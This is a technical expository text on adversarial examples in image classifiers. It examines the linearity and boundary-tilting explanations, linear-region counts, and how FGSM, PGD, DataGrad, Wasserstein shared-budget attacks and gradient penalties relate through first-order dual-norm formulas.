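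A fully connected network shows how this can happen. Two copies of a pixel have the same value in clean images, so gradient descent on those images gives their weights into the same unit identical updates. The difference between their random initial weights therefore remains after training, unless something like weight decay shrinks it. This difference has no effect on clean images, but an adversary can exploit it by moving the two copies in opposite directions. PGD training includes images in which the copies differ, so its updates can correct the weights. This explanation is only approximate for the convolutional networks in the experiment, because they share weights across positions.

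Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that during training, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images, and the gap grew like √d. They suggest that away from the training images, networks tend to return to the kind of gradients they had at initialisation.

They also assembled about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 classes, at 256 pixels per side, and reduced them to smaller sizes. Vulnerability depended on image size in essentially the same way as it did with copied pixels. PGD training gave a better trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability on the full-size photographs than on the reduced ones, so it does not simply discard resolution.

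The theory of initialisation transfers only partly to trained networks. Average-pooling layers, which average small groups of k neighbouring units, have fixed weights of 1/k instead of random weights of typical size 1/√k, so the theory predicts smaller gradients. Trained networks with average pooling were more robust than otherwise similar networks with strided convolutions or max pooling, but less robust than predicted, and their gradients were about ten times as large as at initialisation.

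### Linear classifiers that resist attack

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, reject the argument that adversarial examples arise because many small changes add up. They accept that the adversary's change to the score, w·δ, grows with the number of pixels, but point out that the original score, w·x, can grow just as fast. The attack's success depends on the ratio between the two.

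They enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels per side by interpolation, which multiplied the number of pixels by 51, and added a little noise to both versions. A linear support vector machine had an error of 2.7% at both sizes. Getting 99% of the test images misclassified required an L2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Dividing by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so the larger images were no easier to attack.

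This is compatible with √d growth at initialisation. If the weights have random signs unrelated to the image, the terms of w·x partly cancel and their sum grows like √d. The adversary's terms all have the same sign, so their sum grows like d, and the ratio of the adversary's sum to w·x grows like √d. If instead the weights match a pattern in the image, both sums grow like d and the ratio stays constant. A support vector machine trained on enlarged digits is close to the second case.

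Tanay and Griffin also construct a linear problem without adversarial examples. The left half of each 100-by-100 image is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A support vector machine learns weights near 0 on the left and near 1 on the right. Moving every pixel by ε changes the score by about 5,000ε. This change is large and proportional to the number of pixels, as the linear explanation predicts. However, the margin is also large, because the score has to change by 2,500 to reach the boundary. The adversary must therefore set ε to 0.5 and turn the right half grey, which a person would also regard as halfway between the classes.

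On real images, too, they find that linear classifiers behave differently from deep networks. The perturbations that fool a linear classifier on MNIST are easy to see and resemble the average 3 minus the average 7, while those that fool GoogLeNet on photographs are nearly invisible and look like noise. A complete explanation based on linearity would have to account for this difference.

### Boundary tilting

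Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise when the decision boundary lies close to the data. They compare linear classifiers with the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class whose average image is closer. Its weight vector points from one class average to the other. A linear classifier's deviation angle is the angle between its weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. When the boundary passes through the midpoint between the averages, the distance from each average to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the deviation angle. This distance is largest at 0° and approaches zero as the angle approaches 90°.

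A large tilt need not affect accuracy. If the images hardly vary in some direction, the classifier can put a large weight on that direction without changing many predictions. In one of their examples, the data follow a two-dimensional normal distribution whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° towards the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the predictions. If these are also deviation angles, the distance from the class averages to the boundary falls to about a sixth.

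A tilt adds a component to w in a direction where the images are nearly constant. The bias b can offset the nearly constant change in the score, so the margins on clean images stay almost the same while ‖w‖ increases. An adversary who can move images in that direction gains from the larger norm. Tilting can therefore give a model gradients that are large relative to its margins, and the first-order formula estimates the resulting increase in the robust loss. Random initial weights on copied pixels have the same effect, because clean images don't vary in the direction given by the difference between two copies.

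Tanay and Griffin show that regularisation controls the tilt on MNIST. The deviation angle rose from about 4° with a strong penalty on the weights to about 83° with a weak one, and the perturbations became small and noisy, like the ones that fool GoogLeNet. Test error was lowest at an intermediate penalty. Regularisation had the same effect in the black-and-white problem after they replaced 5% of the images with noise. A regularised classifier tilted by about 3°, while one that fitted every training image tilted by about 87° and became easy to fool.

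So linear models can have either kind of adversarial example, depending on their weights. Tanay and Griffin also suggest that overfitting causes a nonlinear version of tilting in deep networks, but they didn't test this. Overfitting cannot be the only cause of large gradients, since Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that networks have them before training.

### Do attacks stay within one linear region?

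A second objection is that networks may not be linear enough for the explanation to apply. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed an algorithm that finds every point along a line where a piecewise-linear network changes from one affine function to another. It follows the line through each layer and records where a unit switches on or off. They used it to count the linear regions between a clean image and a misclassified FGSM image, and compared the count with that for a random perturbation of the same size.

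The table gives one set of their results. Each value is the number of regions per unit of distance in the FGSM direction divided by the number in the random direction.

| Training | Median ratio | Range for the middle half |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 0.99 to 1.76 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 0.97 to 1.51 |
| DiffAI, a method for provable robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 to 1.38 |

The FGSM images lay many linear regions away from the originals, and for ordinary networks the path from an original to its FGSM image typically crossed more regions than a random path did. Sotoudeh and Thakur take the linear explanation to assume that an image and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region, and they conclude that these results falsify that assumption.

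The number of linear pieces does rule out exact linearity, but Goodfellow and colleagues didn't need that assumption, and their own plot showed several straight segments. How well a straight line approximates a function depends on the size of the changes in slope, not their number. A line can approximate a function with a thousand pieces to within 1% if their slopes all lie between 0.99 and 1.01. But if a function has only two pieces, with slopes of 0 and 10, the approximation from the first piece will be useless in the second.

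A perturbation in the FGSM direction should also cross more kinks per unit of distance than random noise does, even if each kink barely changes the slope. A ReLU changes state when its input passes through zero, and a perturbation aligned with the network's weights tends to move those inputs faster.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognise that a roughly constant gradient would be enough for the linear explanation, so they also compared the gradient at the clean image with the gradients in the regions along the path. The average difference was more than 250%. This is a much more serious problem for the explanation than the number of regions, though how serious depends on which part of the gradient changes.

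For a loss with two inputs, suppose the gradient is (1, 1) at the clean image and becomes (3.5, −1.5) later on the path. The difference, (2.5, −2.5), is 250% of the original gradient in either the L1 or the L2 norm. FGSM moves in the direction (1, 1), where the loss rises at a rate of 1 + 1 = 2 at first and 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 later, so the step increases the loss by exactly as much as the linear approximation predicts. But an adversary who recomputes the gradient at the later point can increase the loss at a rate of 3.5 + 1.5 = 5. FGSM therefore still succeeds after such a change, but the first-order formula underestimates the robust loss.

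The figure also depends on whether the gradient is that of the scores or of the loss. In the logistic regression example with a margin of 2, the score is exactly linear, but the gradient of the loss grows as the attack approaches the decision boundary. Averaged over the path to the boundary, it differs from the initial gradient by nearly 140%. An average over images can also be high because a few images have initial gradients close to zero. The measurement is good evidence against a constant gradient in these networks, but it doesn't show how far the loss along the FGSM path departs from a straight line. Comparing the actual increase in the loss with ε‖g‖₁ would show this.

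### Is linearity the cause?

The finding that fits the linear explanation least well is that robust networks were more linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found up to five times fewer linear regions along the same change of input in networks trained with PGD or DiffAI than in ordinary ones. If linearity by itself made networks vulnerable, we would expect robust networks to be less linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer regions makes a network robust, robust training reduces the number of regions, or some other factor affects both.

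The first-order formula largely explains how a network can be both linear and robust. If the loss is exactly linear over the budget, the adversary can raise it by ε‖g‖₁, which is small when the gradient is small, as in a nearly flat network. The FGSM-trained maxout network, for example, has the same kind of piecewise-linear units as the original but a much lower error under attack. Goodfellow and colleagues themselves argue that networks with a hidden layer can represent functions that stay nearly constant around each training image, which a linear classifier cannot do while still separating the classes.

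Linearity still matters, because a large gradient does little harm if it reverses quickly. For example, the loss 0.01 sin(1000x) has a slope of 10 at x = 0. For ε = 0.1, the first-order formula predicts an increase of 1, but the loss can never rise by more than 0.01. If a network's slope instead stays nearly constant across the perturbation budget, the loss rises by about as much as the formula predicts. Near-linearity therefore helps to explain how a single FGSM step can raise the loss so much. Whether that increase changes the prediction depends on the size of the gradient relative to the margin.

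## Which training methods does the formula unify?

In 2014 and 2015, researchers proposed several ways to train networks against adversarial examples. Some trained on perturbed images, some mixed perturbed images with clean ones, and others added a gradient penalty. To first order, most of these methods minimise the same kind of objective,

average of [ L(x) + λR(g) ],

where R measures the size of the input gradient g and λ is the weight of the penalty. The methods differ in their choice of R and λ, which corresponds to what they allow the adversary to do.

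### One family for every norm

Lyu and colleagues unified the methods for Lp budgets. Their family has one member for each p:

L(x) + ε‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Training on FGSM images corresponds to p = ∞. "A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples" favours p = 2, which it calls standard gradient regularisation. The training program never computes the penalty. At each step it computes g, the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, adds the allowed perturbation that most increases the linear approximation of the loss, and updates the weights on the perturbed image alone. This takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

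In their main experiment, a fully connected maxout network made 94 errors on the 10,000 clean MNIST test images after training with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Adding FGSM training reduced this to 84 errors in Goodfellow and colleagues' experiments, and adding the p = 2 method reduced it to 78. A count this size varies by about 9 by chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues later averaged 78 errors with a larger network, so the result doesn't show that p = 2 is better than FGSM training. On CIFAR-10, the p = 2 method lowered the error of a small convolutional network from 12.93% to 12.28%.

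Lyu and colleagues measured robustness only with Gaussian noise. With a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, the p = 2 method reduced the MNIST network's error from 2.42% to 1.29%, but it hardly changed the error on CIFAR-10 (16.88% against 16.80%). Random noise has only a small component along the input gradient, so these tests are weak evidence about robustness to attacks.

They also linked the p = 2 method to training with noise. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ raises the average loss by about σ²/2 times the sum of the second derivatives along the pixel axes. With their outer-product approximation to the second derivatives, this becomes σ²‖g‖₂²/2, the same as their second-order term for an L2 attack of length σ. On MNIST, the noise is about 28 times as long as the attack, and it has no counterpart to the attack's first-order term σ‖g‖₂.

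### DataGrad

Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, start from the penalty instead of the attack. Their framework, DataGrad, minimises

λ₀L₀(x) + λ₁R₁(∇ₓL₁(x)) + … + λₘRₘ(∇ₓLₘ(x)).

Each penalty can use its own loss and its own measure of gradient size. With a single loss and λ₀ = 1, the objective is L(x) + λR(g).

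To avoid computing second derivatives of the loss, DataGrad approximates the weight gradient of R(g) with two ordinary rounds of backpropagation:

1. Compute the weight gradient and the input gradient g at x.
2. Compute y, the derivative of R with respect to g. If R is the L1 norm, y = sign(g).
3. Move the image to x + φy, where φ is a small constant.
4. Compute the weight gradient at the new image.
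5. Subtract the weight gradient at x and divide the difference by φ.

This works because the derivative of R(g) with respect to the weights equals the rate at which the weight gradient changes as the image moves in the direction y. Writing G(x) for the weight gradient at x, the full update direction is

(1 − λ/φ) G(x) + (λ/φ) G(x + φy).

The update is therefore a weighted mix of training on the clean image and training on a perturbed one. With the L1 norm, the perturbed image is the FGSM image with budget φ.

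Setting λ = φ/2 weights clean and perturbed images equally, as Goodfellow and colleagues did, and gives the same penalty weight as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' Proposition 3. With λ = φ, training uses only perturbed images, as in the 2015 methods of Lyu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues, and Nøkland.

These methods omit a term from the weight gradient by ignoring how the perturbation depends on the weights, but this matters less than Ororbia and colleagues suggest. For FGSM, the term is zero unless an entry of the input gradient is zero, because slight changes in the weights don't change the signs. The term is also zero when the perturbation is an exact maximiser on the edge of its budget, although they expect otherwise. Changing the weights then only slides the perturbation along the edge, where the loss is flat to first order.

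The DataGrad paper also treats a 2014 method by Gu and Rigazio as an approximation to DataGrad. Gu and Rigazio's method penalises the derivative of each layer with respect to that layer's own input. By the chain rule, small layer derivatives keep the input gradient small, but the layer penalties don't measure its size.

### What DataGrad's experiments show

The main experiment used MNIST and networks with three hidden layers of 784 ReLU units. The attack on each network used FGSM images made from that network's own gradients.

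| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy, ε = 0.05 | Accuracy, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.99% | 49.06% | 10.83% |
| L1 weight decay | 98.41% | 71.69% | 30.05% |
| DataGrad with the L1 norm | 98.83% | 94.41% | 83.74% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to weight decay, because Ororbia and colleagues chose each network's settings by its accuracy on validation images. The L1 weight decay network in the table reached 23.28% accuracy on FGSM images made with the ordinary network at ε = 0.1. A network with ten times as much decay reached 74.35%, but its clean accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower. DataGrad still did better, with 94.27%.

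Their detailed results also test how closely the update matches the penalty it approximates. The next table compares three networks trained with the same penalty weight (λ = 0.01) but different step lengths φ. The attack again uses the ordinary network's FGSM images at ε = 0.1.

| Step length φ | Share of perturbed images, λ/φ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 98.36% | 55.16% |
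| 0.05 | 0.2 | 98.62% | 85.78% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 98.83% | 94.27% |

Accuracy under attack rose from 55% to 94% as φ increased, even though the perturbed images had less weight in training. If the loss were linear over these distances, φ would not matter and all three networks would minimise the same objective. Longer steps probably helped because they add information about the loss further from the image, which the gradient at x does not contain. The methods that DataGrad unifies can therefore produce very different networks at practical budgets.

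Ororbia and colleagues also trained a network to recognise digits and predict how far an image had been rotated. The rotation task barely helped on its own (17.20% accuracy on the same attack images), but combining it with an L1 gradient penalty raised accuracy to 97.50%. Because this network also trained on rotated copies of the images, the extra data may partly explain the improvement.

### Any set of perturbations

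The derivation of the first-order formula doesn't require the permitted perturbations to form a norm ball. For any closed and bounded set S that contains zero, the largest increase in the linear part is

h_S(g) = max g·δ, over all δ in S.

This is the support function of S. For a norm ball of radius ε, it is ε‖g‖_dual.

Support functions make attacks easy to combine. With g = (3, −4, 0, 0), an L-infinity attack with budget 0.1 gains 0.7 and an L2 attack with budget 0.15 gains 0.75. An adversary who must choose one attack gains the larger amount, 0.75, while one who can add the two perturbations gains 0.7 + 0.75 = 1.45.

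Gong and colleagues divide the image into patches and give the perturbation on each patch its own L2 budget of ε. The penalty is then ε times the sum of the L2 norms of the gradient on each patch. For g = (3, 4, 1, 0), split into two pairs, this is 5ε + ε = 6ε, which is between the L2 penalty of 5.1ε and the L1 penalty of 8ε. They intended this penalty to make whole patches of the saliency map go to zero.

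#### Pixels that must stay between 0 and 1

Under an L-infinity budget of ε, a pixel with value xᵢ can rise by at most min(ε, 1 − xᵢ) and fall by at most min(ε, xᵢ). The penalty multiplies each |gᵢ| by the largest allowed change in xᵢ in the direction of gᵢ's sign, then sums over all pixels. The table shows three pixels with ε = 0.1.

| Pixel value | Gradient entry | Room to move | Contribution to the penalty |
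|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The correct penalty is 0.35, whereas ε‖g‖₁ is 0.6. If every gradient entry changed sign, all three pixels could move by the full 0.1 and the correct penalty would be 0.6. The correct penalty is therefore not a norm of the gradient, because reversing a vector never changes its norm.

#### Colour changes

Xie, He and Fang (2026), in *TaFD*, apply the same idea to an adversary who shifts an image's colours. They describe a colour change by a few parameters, such as hue or saturation, and differentiate the image with respect to each one. The resulting directions span a small subspace V, and the restricted dual norm is

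max g·z, over all z in V with ‖z‖ ≤ 1.

To first order, the average robust loss against small colour changes equals the average clean loss plus the budget times the average restricted dual norm of the input gradient.

For example, suppose the adversary can only add one constant to all the red values, another to the green and a third to the blue, each at most ε in size. The signed gradient entries are then summed within each channel, so positive and negative entries cancel. On a CIFAR-10 image, if every entry has the same magnitude a and a random sign, the L1 norm is 3,072a, but the restricted dual norm is about 77a.

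Xie and colleagues use the two norms to explain why training against both pixel noise and colour changes is difficult. They assume that the input gradient must have a dot product of at least C with some direction u that matters for the task. For L2 budgets, the shortest gradient that satisfies this has length C/‖u‖₂. If the gradient must also be perpendicular to V, so that colour changes have no first-order effect, the minimum length becomes C divided by the distance from u to V. With C = 1, u = (0.6, 0.8) and V the horizontal axis, the minimum length rises from 1 to 1.25, which increases the pixel-noise penalty by 25%.

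Their results on CIFAR-100, a 100-class version of CIFAR-10, fit this account. One existing method for joint training reached 25.5% accuracy against an L-infinity attack and 2.9% against a colour attack. Another reached 4.7% and 30.3%. Their method, which sends images to separate parts of the network according to the suspected attack, reached 13.6% and 37.4%.

However, the assumption about u is questionable because it requires the gradient of the loss to stay above a fixed size, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks as a network becomes more confident in the correct class. A requirement on the gradients of the class scores would be easier to justify, but the theorem would no longer concern the loss directly.

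### A cost in place of a budget

An adversary with a hard budget moves every image by the full ε, however little it gains. Suppose instead that the adversary can make perturbations of any size but pays ‖δ‖²/(2λ) for them. Against the linear part of the loss, the largest gain after paying the cost is

max [ g·δ − ‖δ‖²/(2λ) ] = (λ/2) ‖g‖_dual².

For a perturbation of size t, the best direction raises the first-order loss by t‖g‖_dual, and the quadratic term subtracts t²/(2λ). The difference is largest at t = λ‖g‖_dual, where it equals the squared penalty (λ/2)‖g‖_dual².

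Squared penalties correspond to an adversary who makes larger changes to images with larger gradients. With λ = 0.1, a gradient with dual norm 1 leads to a perturbation of size 0.1 and a penalty of 0.05, while a gradient with dual norm 3 leads to a perturbation of size 0.3 and a penalty of 0.45. Tripling the gradient multiplies the squared penalty by nine but only triples the penalty from a hard budget. Double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun introduced in the early 1990s, uses the L2 version of the squared penalty.

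In DataGrad's second variant, the size of the perturbation depends on the gradient's length. The penalty is the squared L2 norm of the input gradient g, whose derivative is 2g, so the perturbed image is x + 2φg. When Ororbia and colleagues attacked networks with perturbations of this form, accuracy never fell below 92%. They concluded that L2 perturbations are of little concern, but this attack barely changes an image whose gradient is small. An L2 attack with a fixed budget would perturb the image in the same direction but use the whole budget.

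#### From costs to penalties and back

Gong and colleagues extend this to other costs. If an adversary pays h(δ) for a perturbation, the penalty is

h\*(g) = max over δ of [ g·δ − h(δ) ].

The function h\* is the Fenchel conjugate of h. A hard budget is the special case in which h is zero inside the permitted set and infinite outside it. The table lists other cases.

| Adversary's cost | Gradient penalty |
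|---|---|
| ‖δ‖₂²/(4ε) | ε‖g‖₂² |
| Free up to ε₁ per pixel, then (\|δᵢ\| − ε₁)²/(4ε₂) | ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂² (elastic net) |
| Sum of δᵢ²/(4εaᵢ), with positive weights aᵢ | ε times the sum of aᵢgᵢ² |

For any convex h that meets a mild continuity condition, taking the conjugate twice returns h. A designer can therefore start from the desired penalty and work out which adversary to train against. A Fenchel conjugate is always convex, so no adversary produces a penalty that is not convex in g, such as the sum of √|gᵢ|.

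Gong and colleagues tested several training methods on Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet. They measured the sparsity of the saliency maps with the Gini index, which is higher when a few pixels account for most of the map. The index was 46.5% after ordinary training and 56.7% after L-infinity training with ε = 0.01. At ε = 0.1 it reached 65.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 89.0% to 78.9%. The elastic net gave values between 54.4% and 61.8%, while the patch penalty gave at most 52.7%. The patch penalty's lower score makes sense because the index measures sparsity across individual pixels.

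Another experiment aimed to make a bird classifier rely on the same parts of a photograph as human experts, whose gaze the dataset records. It used the weighted penalty from the last row of the table, with larger weights where experts looked less. As ε rose from 0 to 5, the overlap between the top 5% of pixels in the saliency map and the gaze map increased from 33.4% to 50.6%, while accuracy fell from 67.6% to 65.0%. But the weights were negative on the pixels that experts looked at most, so training rewarded larger gradients there. The conjugate formula does not cover negative weights, because a negative cost would let the adversary gain without limit.

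#### When the cost is too low

The identity between cost and penalty is exact for the linearised loss but can be far off for a curved one. For L = x² with the cost δ²/(2λ), the first-order penalty is 2λx², while the exact maximum of the increase in loss minus the cost is 2λx²/(1 − 2λ) when λ < 1/2.

| λ | First-order penalty | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2x² | 0.25x² |
| 0.4 | 0.8x² | 4x² |
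| 0.5 or more | at least x² | unlimited if x ≠ 0 |

At λ = 0.5, the penalty on the perturbation grows no faster than the curvature term of the loss, so it doesn't limit how far the adversary moves. A hard budget avoids this problem because it bounds the perturbation regardless of the loss's shape.

### A budget shared across the data

The third kind of adversary has the shared budget introduced earlier, which limits a Wasserstein distance. To turn one distribution of images into another, we need a plan that specifies where each image goes. For a plan of order r, the total cost is

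( average of ‖distance moved‖^r )^(1/r).

The Wasserstein distance is the lowest cost of any plan. A Wasserstein ball of radius ε contains every distribution within distance ε of the data. For r = ∞, a plan's cost is the largest distance it moves any image, so the ball lets each image move by up to ε. With smaller values of r, some images can move farther than ε if others move less. No plan may change an image's label.

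In this notation, the sensitivity theorem of Bartl and colleagues gives the first-order penalty

ε ( average of ‖g‖_dual^s )^(1/s), with 1/r + 1/s = 1.

The penalty follows from applying the dual-norm argument twice. Within one image, the adversary gains the size of the perturbation times the dual norm of the gradient. Across images, the adversary chooses the perturbation sizes, subject to a bound on their norm of order r. By Hölder's inequality, the best choice gives the norm of order s of the gradients' dual norms.

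The table shows two equally likely images whose gradients have dual norms 1 and 3. The coefficient is the penalty divided by ε.

| Order r | Order s | Coefficient | Size of first perturbation | Size of second perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 2 | ε | ε |
| 2 | 2 | 2.24 | 0.45ε | 1.34ε |
| 1.5 | 3 | 2.41 | 0.17ε | 1.55ε |
| approaching 1 | ∞ | approaching 3 | approaching 0 | approaching 2ε |

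If Υ denotes the coefficient, as in Bartl and colleagues' notation, each perturbation has size ε(‖g‖_dual/Υ)^(s−1). When r = 2, this size is proportional to the dual norm of the gradient, and the second image takes 90% of the budget, measured by the squared size of the perturbations. An adversary penalized for the squared size of each perturbation behaves the same way if λ = ε/Υ. The shared budget in effect applies the same penalty to every image, and the adversary makes larger perturbations where the gradient is larger.

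#### Conditions

The theorem does not apply at r = 1, where moving all of an image's probability a given distance counts the same as moving a thousandth of it a thousand times as far. The worst case can therefore depend on the loss far from the data. The theorem also requires that no data lie on the boundary of the permitted region. Real images often violate this condition, because when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, an image with even one exactly black or white pixel lies on the boundary. For such images, the support function for bounded pixels should replace the dual norm.

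#### How the best model changes

Bartl and colleagues also calculate how robust training changes the best model. If the clean loss has a single best set of weights and its matrix of second derivatives there, H, is invertible, a small budget changes the weights by approximately

−εH⁻¹∇Υ,

where ∇Υ is the derivative of the coefficient with respect to the weights. Minimising the clean loss plus εΥ gives the same first-order change. This goes further than showing that the two objectives have similar values, but large networks usually violate the conditions because many sets of weights fit the data equally well.

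The formula also shows how the weights shrink in square-root Lasso, which corresponds to L-infinity attacks with r = 2. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have a mean square of 1, the root-mean-square residual is 1 and ε = 0.1. Each least-squares weight then moves towards zero by about 0.1, so (1.5, −3, 0.3) becomes about (1.4, −2.9, 0.2). An L2 attack instead shrinks all the weights by about 3%, to (1.46, −2.91, 0.29). Bartl and colleagues found that the approximation for square-root Lasso closely matched the exact solution on 2,000 simulated examples with ten features.

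### Attacks and accuracy estimates from the theorem

Bai and colleagues use the theorem to build an attack. At each step, every image moves in the direction that most increases its loss to first order, by an amount proportional to (‖g‖_dual/Υ)^(s−1), and a projection keeps the whole dataset within the shared budget. When r = ∞, the exponent is zero, so every image moves the same distance. If the perturbations are also measured in the L-infinity norm, the attack is FGSM with one step and PGD with several.

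They tested the attack with r = 2 on networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust image classifiers. The table gives the average accuracy on CIFAR-10. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks with a separate budget for each image.

| Attack | L-infinity, ε = 8/255 | L2, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, separate budgets | 57.66% | 75.78% |
| Shared budget, cross-entropy loss | 61.32% | 74.62% |
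| Shared budget, DLR loss | 79.00% | 78.69% |
| Shared budget, ReDLR loss | 45.46% | 61.69% |

An adversary with a shared budget can always copy one with separate budgets, so the accuracies above AutoAttack's show that the attack fell short. The changes that most raise the average loss may do little to lower accuracy. Cross-entropy has large gradients on misclassified images, so the attack uses much of its budget on images that are already wrong. DLR, a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and its closest rival's, can also be raised by changing these images further. Bai and colleagues' ReDLR loss is the same as DLR except that it is zero once an image is misclassified, which leaves more of the budget for the other images.

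The theorem also gives a fast estimate of robust accuracy. Let V be the average clean loss and W the average loss on misclassified images. To first order, Bai and colleagues show that

robust accuracy / clean accuracy ≥ 1 − εΥ/(W − V).

For example, if V = 0.5, W = 2.5, Υ = 10 and ε = 2/255, the attack can raise the average loss by about 0.078 and remove at most 3.9% of the clean accuracy.

This bound assumes that a small attack barely changes the distribution of images within the correctly classified and misclassified groups. But an image that only just crosses the decision boundary may have a loss well below W, so the adversary could flip more images with the same increase in loss. At ε = 8/255, the estimated lower bound was higher than the measured robust accuracy for some networks, so it is not a guarantee at that budget. Its advantage is that it is much faster to compute than running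 AutoAttack. For 100 images, Bai and colleagues computed this bound and a matching upper bound in 0.2 to 1.5 seconds, depending on the network, while AutoAttack took 175 to 2,369 seconds.

Bai and colleagues also derive guarantees for unseen data by treating the difference between the training set and the true distribution as another Wasserstein perturbation. Their bound on this difference shrinks like N^(−1/d), where N is the number of examples and d the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, with N = 50,000 and d = 3,072, this factor is 0.996, so the guarantee is almost uninformative for real images. They propose two training methods based on the theorem but do not test them.

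### Which equivalences are exact?

Some of these equivalences hold at any budget, while others require small perturbations.

| Equivalence | Where it holds |
|---|---|
| The best attack on a linearised loss and the corresponding support function, conjugate or shared-budget penalty | Exact |
| A Wasserstein ball with r = ∞ and a separate budget of ε for each image | Exact for any loss |
| DataGrad's update and a weighted mix of clean and perturbed images | Exact for any step length φ |
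| Linear regression with a shared L-infinity budget and r = 2, and square-root Lasso | Exact, with the same best weights |
| DataGrad's update and the gradient of its penalised objective | First order |
| A network's robust loss and its clean loss plus a gradient penalty | First order |

Methods that compare a network's predictions before and after a perturbation don't fit the first-order formula. Virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues proposed in 2015, looks for the perturbation that most changes the predicted probabilities and does not need the correct label. It measures the change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise. The divergence is therefore at its minimum at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero. DataGrad's perturbation would also be zero for this loss, although Ororbia and colleagues count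 virtual adversarial training as a case of DataGrad.

TRADES, a widely used training method that adds a penalty of the same kind to the clean loss, has the same property when it uses the KL divergence. Bai and colleagues show that it fits an extended Wasserstein min-max problem. Its first-order penalty is still zero, and the leading term is

(ε²/2) max v·Fv, over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1,

where F is the matrix of second derivatives of the divergence at δ = 0. Such methods penalise how sensitive the predictions are to the input, but the effect starts at order ε².

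## Does penalising the input gradient work as well as adversarial training?

Against L-infinity attacks of one or two brightness levels out of 255, penalising the input gradient works almost as well as adversarial training. Against larger attacks, adversarial training is usually better. The margin depends on how the penalty is computed and whether the network's activation functions are smooth.

### Differentiating a gradient norm

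To train with the penalised loss L(x) + λ‖g‖_dual, the program needs its gradient with respect to the weights. Because g is already a derivative, this involves second derivatives: the rate at which each pixel's gradient entry changes as each weight changes. For a CIFAR-10 image and a network with a million weights, there are about three billion such rates. Fortunately, the program needs only one combination of them for each weight, and double backpropagation computes these combinations without listing every rate:

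1. Run the network forward to compute L(x).
2. Backpropagate to the pixels to obtain g, keeping a record of every operation.
3. Add λ times the dual norm of g to the loss.
4. Backpropagate from this total to the weights, through the operations of both earlier passes.

The last step takes more time and memory than ordinary backpropagation because the record is longer. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) counts five network passes per batch for training with the gradient penalty, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps.

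### Holding the perturbation fixed

As the derivation of the formula mentioned, holding v\* fixed gives the same weight gradient. To see why, let v\* attain the dual norm at the current weights, and suppose that a change in the weights changes the input gradient from g to g′. By the definition of the dual norm,

‖g′‖_dual ≥ v\*·g′, with equality when g′ = g.

If v\* is held fixed as the weights change, the dual norm of g is never less than v\*·g, and the two are equal at the current weights. Their difference therefore has a minimum there, and if it is differentiable, its derivative there is zero. The dual norm then has the same weight gradient as v\*·g.

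For example, suppose g = (3w, 4) for a single weight w, and the attack norm is L2. At w = 1 the gradient is (3, 4), its norm is 5 and v\* = (0.6, 0.8). Differentiating the norm √(9w² + 16) at w = 1 gives 9/5 = 1.8. Holding v\* fixed gives v\* · g = 0.6 × 3w + 0.8 × 4 = 1.8w + 3.2, whose derivative is also 1.8.

The argument fails only where the norm is not differentiable. For the L2 norm, this happens at g = 0. For the L1 norm, it happens wherever an entry of g is zero. For example, if g = (w, 4), the L1 norm is |w| + 4, whose slope is −1 when w < 0 and 1 when w > 0, so it has no derivative at w = 0.

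### One-step adversarial training as an estimate of the penalty

With v\* fixed, v\*·g is the rate at which the loss rises as the image moves in the direction v\*. The program can estimate it from the loss at two images a distance h apart:

‖g‖_dual ≈ [ L(x + hv\*) − L(x) ] / h.

This is a finite difference. As in DataGrad, its weight gradient takes only ordinary backpropagation at two images. One-step adversarial training is the case in which the step and the penalty weight both equal ε, because for any loss

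L(x + εv\*) = L(x) + ε × [ L(x + εv\*) − L(x) ] / ε.

Training on one-step attacks therefore differs from training with the exact penalty only in the step used to measure the slope. Double backpropagation measures the slope at the clean image, while a one-step attack measures the average slope over the whole budget. In the earlier logistic regression example, with a margin of 2 and ‖w‖₁ = 10, the exact gradient norm is 1.19, but the finite difference with a step of 0.1 is 1.86.

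Finlay and Oberman (2021), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, choose the step and the penalty weight separately, and they square the norm. For L2 attacks, let u = g/‖g‖₂ and let D be the finite difference in that direction with step h. Their program minimises L(x) + λD² while holding u fixed. If G(x) is the weight gradient of the loss at x, the update direction is

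(1 − c) G(x) + c G(x + hu), with c = 2λD/h.

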